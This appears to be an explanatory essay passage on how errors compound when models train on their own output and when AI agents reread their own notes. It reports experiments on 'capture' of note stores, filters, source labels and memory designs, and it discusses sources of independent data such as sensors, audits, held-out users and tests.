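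Real models don't fit their data perfectly, so a steady supply of fresh data seems more likely to limit their error in the long run than to remove it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a common type of image generator and finds that one source of error, called truncation, makes successive models drift from the real data even when every round includes a fixed share of real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that training stays within a bounded region if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold.

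### Agents that read their own notes

A system can also entrench a mistake without retraining. Many AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over several steps, save notes and read them later. If a wrong note leads to a wrong answer, the agent may save that answer as another note.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. In the main experiment, the agent started with ten notes about an invented company, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, it saw eight notes picked at random, answered a plain question about the figure and added its answer to the notes. The prompt contained no warning about errors. The store was append-only (the agent could add notes, but nobody could change or delete any), so the one true note stayed and at most 159 of the final 160 notes could be false.

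The researchers ran five models on 44 versions of the task. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the notes false, an outcome they call capture. Another 39 ended with less than a third false, and only eight ended in between. The average share of false notes was 79 per cent, but only 18 runs came within ten points of it.

Two runs of the same model, Gemma 3 27B, show how this happens. In both, seven of the first eight notes it saw were false. In one run it answered correctly anyway, and went on to give the right figure in 148 of its 150 answers. In the other it copied the false figure and never gave the right one.

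Chen and colleagues explain these outcomes with the copy probability, the chance that the agent gives a false answer when a given number of the notes it sees are false. This probability rises with the number of false notes, so a false answer makes further false answers more likely, and a true answer makes them less likely. When the researchers replaced the model with a coin flip that ignored the notes, many runs ended in the middle. When they replaced each model with a random process that used its measured copy probabilities, the process ended in capture about as often as the model did (for Gemma, 61 per cent of runs against the model's 68).

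A rare falsehood tends to spread when the agent's probability of copying a single false note it sees is above one divided by the number of notes shown. Suppose the agent sees eight notes, and a small share f of all notes is false. The eight include a false one with probability of about 8f. If the agent copies a single false note with probability c, its next note is false with probability of about 8f × c, which is more than f when c is above 1/8.

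The researchers also tested the threshold on real facts, the capitals of 36 places, using a different real capital as the false answer for each. It correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs, though this is less impressive if most runs went in the same direction. When all eight notes were false, the models copied the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the capitals they had learned least well and 41 per cent for those they had learned best. The figure for the invented company was 100 per cent, so the invented example exaggerates the danger.

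Capture occurred in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues had expected the leading commercial models to resist it better and had predicted capture in fewer than half of their runs. Both models are now well behind the strongest ones, so these results don't show how current models would do.

A captured store can still contain some correct notes. When 90 per cent of the notes were false, four of the models answered correctly only 13 to 23 per cent of the time. But when the researchers drew new notes and asked again, up to eight times in all, the right answer appeared at least once for 63 to 75 per cent of the questions. Asking repeatedly can therefore reveal that the notes disagree, but not which answer is right.

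### Early checks, filters and labels

The researchers then added true notes from outside at the start, at even intervals or at the end. The table shows the share of runs that ended in capture in each case. When they added none, it was 47 per cent.

| True notes added during 150 steps | All at the start | Evenly spaced | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
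| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Five early notes helped more than 45 late ones. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so a single run changes it by about seven points, but a repeat with 220 runs per schedule produced the same ranking.

Part of the reason is that true notes dilute false ones more when the store is small. Adding fifteen true notes to a store of ten reduces the false share to 40 per cent of its earlier value, while adding them to a store of 145 reduces it only to 91 per cent. Early notes also affect what the agent reads and writes from then on. The same arithmetic applies to a growing pool of training data, but in Hardt's mixture, which discards old data, the order of the fresh shares does not affect the final error.

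This doesn't fully explain why the outcome is settled so soon. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the change in the false share after two steps predicted how the run would end, even though it was arithmetically possible for the store to reach either extreme until about step 49. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this.

A filter that checks new notes against old ones can make matters worse if most of the old ones are false. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that saved an answer only if it agreed with most of the notes the agent had just read. This helped when the store was mostly true at the start, but when it was mostly false, the filter rejected the corrections. Three of the models ended with an average of 73, 75 and 93 per cent of their notes false without the filter, and all three reached the maximum of about 99.4 per cent with it.

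*ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a filter that checks each new fact against the text it came from. A language model judges several times whether the text supports the fact, and the agent saves the fact only if the average score is high enough. This reduced false memories on three benchmarks. Its main drawback was losing facts that the source only implied. Unlike user behaviour, a source document doesn't change when the agent makes a mistake, unless an agent wrote the document.

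Labelling each note with its source helped less than Chen and colleagues had predicted. When nine of the ten original notes in the store were false, labels reduced capture in only two of the five models, because the agent had no reason to trust outside notes more than its own. One model's rate of copying false notes fell from 80 to 22 per cent, but another's rose from 31 to 58. In a further test, all five models did best with labels that tracked the truth, worse with random ones and worst with misleading ones. Partly accurate labels didn't reliably give results in between. Labelling a note "written by the model" therefore helps only if the other notes are more accurate.

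These results come from a small, artificial store with one topic, and they depend on how the agent retrieves its notes. Chen and colleagues chose notes at random, whereas many real systems search for those most similar to the question. In a test with two models, similarity search kept returning the same eight notes. Capture fell from 53 to 3 per cent when one note in ten was false at the start, and rose from 93 to 100 per cent when nine in ten were. Similarity search seems to preserve whatever the store contained at the start, which makes it even more important to check the earliest notes. The experiments don't show how often this happens to agents in everyday use.

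### Memories that can change

If an agent can replace its notes, it need not end up at one of two extremes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, describe a memory with four entries for each task, whose contents change as the agent gains experience. Let p be the chance that a correct entry becomes wrong at the next update, and q the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. In the long run, the share of wrong entries settles where equal numbers change in each direction, at

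p / (p + q)

With p at 2 per cent and q at 8 per cent, a fifth of the entries end up wrong, whatever the memory contained at first. This assumes that both rates stay constant. If wrong entries cause the agent to make more errors, p rises with the number of wrong entries, and the two extremes could return.

Yang and colleagues also found that when they made an agent try neglected memories more often, it gathered more feedback on them but did worse at its tasks. An agent usually reads several memories before a task, and if it succeeds, all of them get credit, including irrelevant ones. More trials of this kind therefore can't separate useful memories from those that were merely present when the agent succeeded. That requires comparing the agent's results with and without a particular memory. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) models agents that can discover and remove bad memories as they reuse them.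 In that model, a higher exploration rate brings the store to its final mix of good and bad memories sooner but doesn't change the mix.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that after a wrong rule is deleted, an agent may derive it again from the records of what it did under that rule. They tested an agent that stores only its actions and their results, works out guidance when a task needs it, and then discards that guidance. Across three sets of tasks and three language models, this agent had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons with other designs. Old records can still mislead it, but the results stored with them give it some chance of noticing.

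Replacing a false memory with a verified one is better still. *StateWise* (2026) reports that removing a single wrong record reduced the harm an agent did but left it without information it needed, while correcting the record let it finish the task safely. Even then, the agent has to use the evidence. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory recorded that it was in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next memory had the right room but still recorded something in the pot.

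### Where independent data can come from

As more people consult a model, fewer of their choices are independent of it. Experts can still label data, but *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts' time is expensive and that their feedback may become less informative as models reach their level. The survey describes how models can instead select existing data, learn by running code and using simulators, or generate new data. Generated data adds no outside evidence unless something other than the model checks it, and existing data may include older models' output. Running code does provide new evidence, because the result doesn't depend on what the model predicted.

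**Sensors** can measure an outcome without asking anyone's opinion. If a city put cameras on routes A and B, it could time both roads even if every driver trusted the app, as long as a few cars still used B. The city would have to choose camera locations without using the app's traffic data, since putting cameras only on busy roads would again leave B without a record. The measurements would still reflect the app's influence on traffic. If its advice jams route A, the camera will correctly record a slow road.

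**Audits** compare a random sample of a system's decisions with better evidence, and they need little data. If about 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually estimate that rate to within about two points, whether the system makes ten thousand decisions or ten million. But if engineers mixed those 400 cases with a million model-labelled ones for training, Taori and Hashimoto's factor would be about 2,500, making the bound too loose to be useful. It is usually better to keep audit data separate, or at least to give it much more weight. Auditors should also reach their own verdict before they see the system's.

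**Held-out users** are a randomly chosen group who get no advice from the system. Their behaviour shows what people would do without it, but only if they don't get the same advice elsewhere. A driver without the app may follow a friend who has it, or use a competitor's app that learned from the same trips. People who used the system before may have adopted its mistakes, so new users are a better choice. The group also misses any help the system would have given, which is acceptable for film recommendations but not for a treatment that doctors know works.

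**Proofs and tests** depend least on a model's popularity. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, no matter how many people or models believe the theorem. A software test runs the code and checks the result. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies this idea to agents' notes. The agent tries out each lesson in a temporary memory and saves it permanently only if it passes. Agents that did this performed better and saved fewer harmful lessons than agents that relied on reflection or ordinary memory.

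However, these checks cover only what somebody thought to specify. If a model misunderstands a task and writes both the code and the tests, the code can pass and still be wrong. A proof checker can't verify that a formal theorem matches what its author meant. Many important questions have no such test. For example, no program can test whether a patient who died would have survived with the treatment that the hospital withheld.
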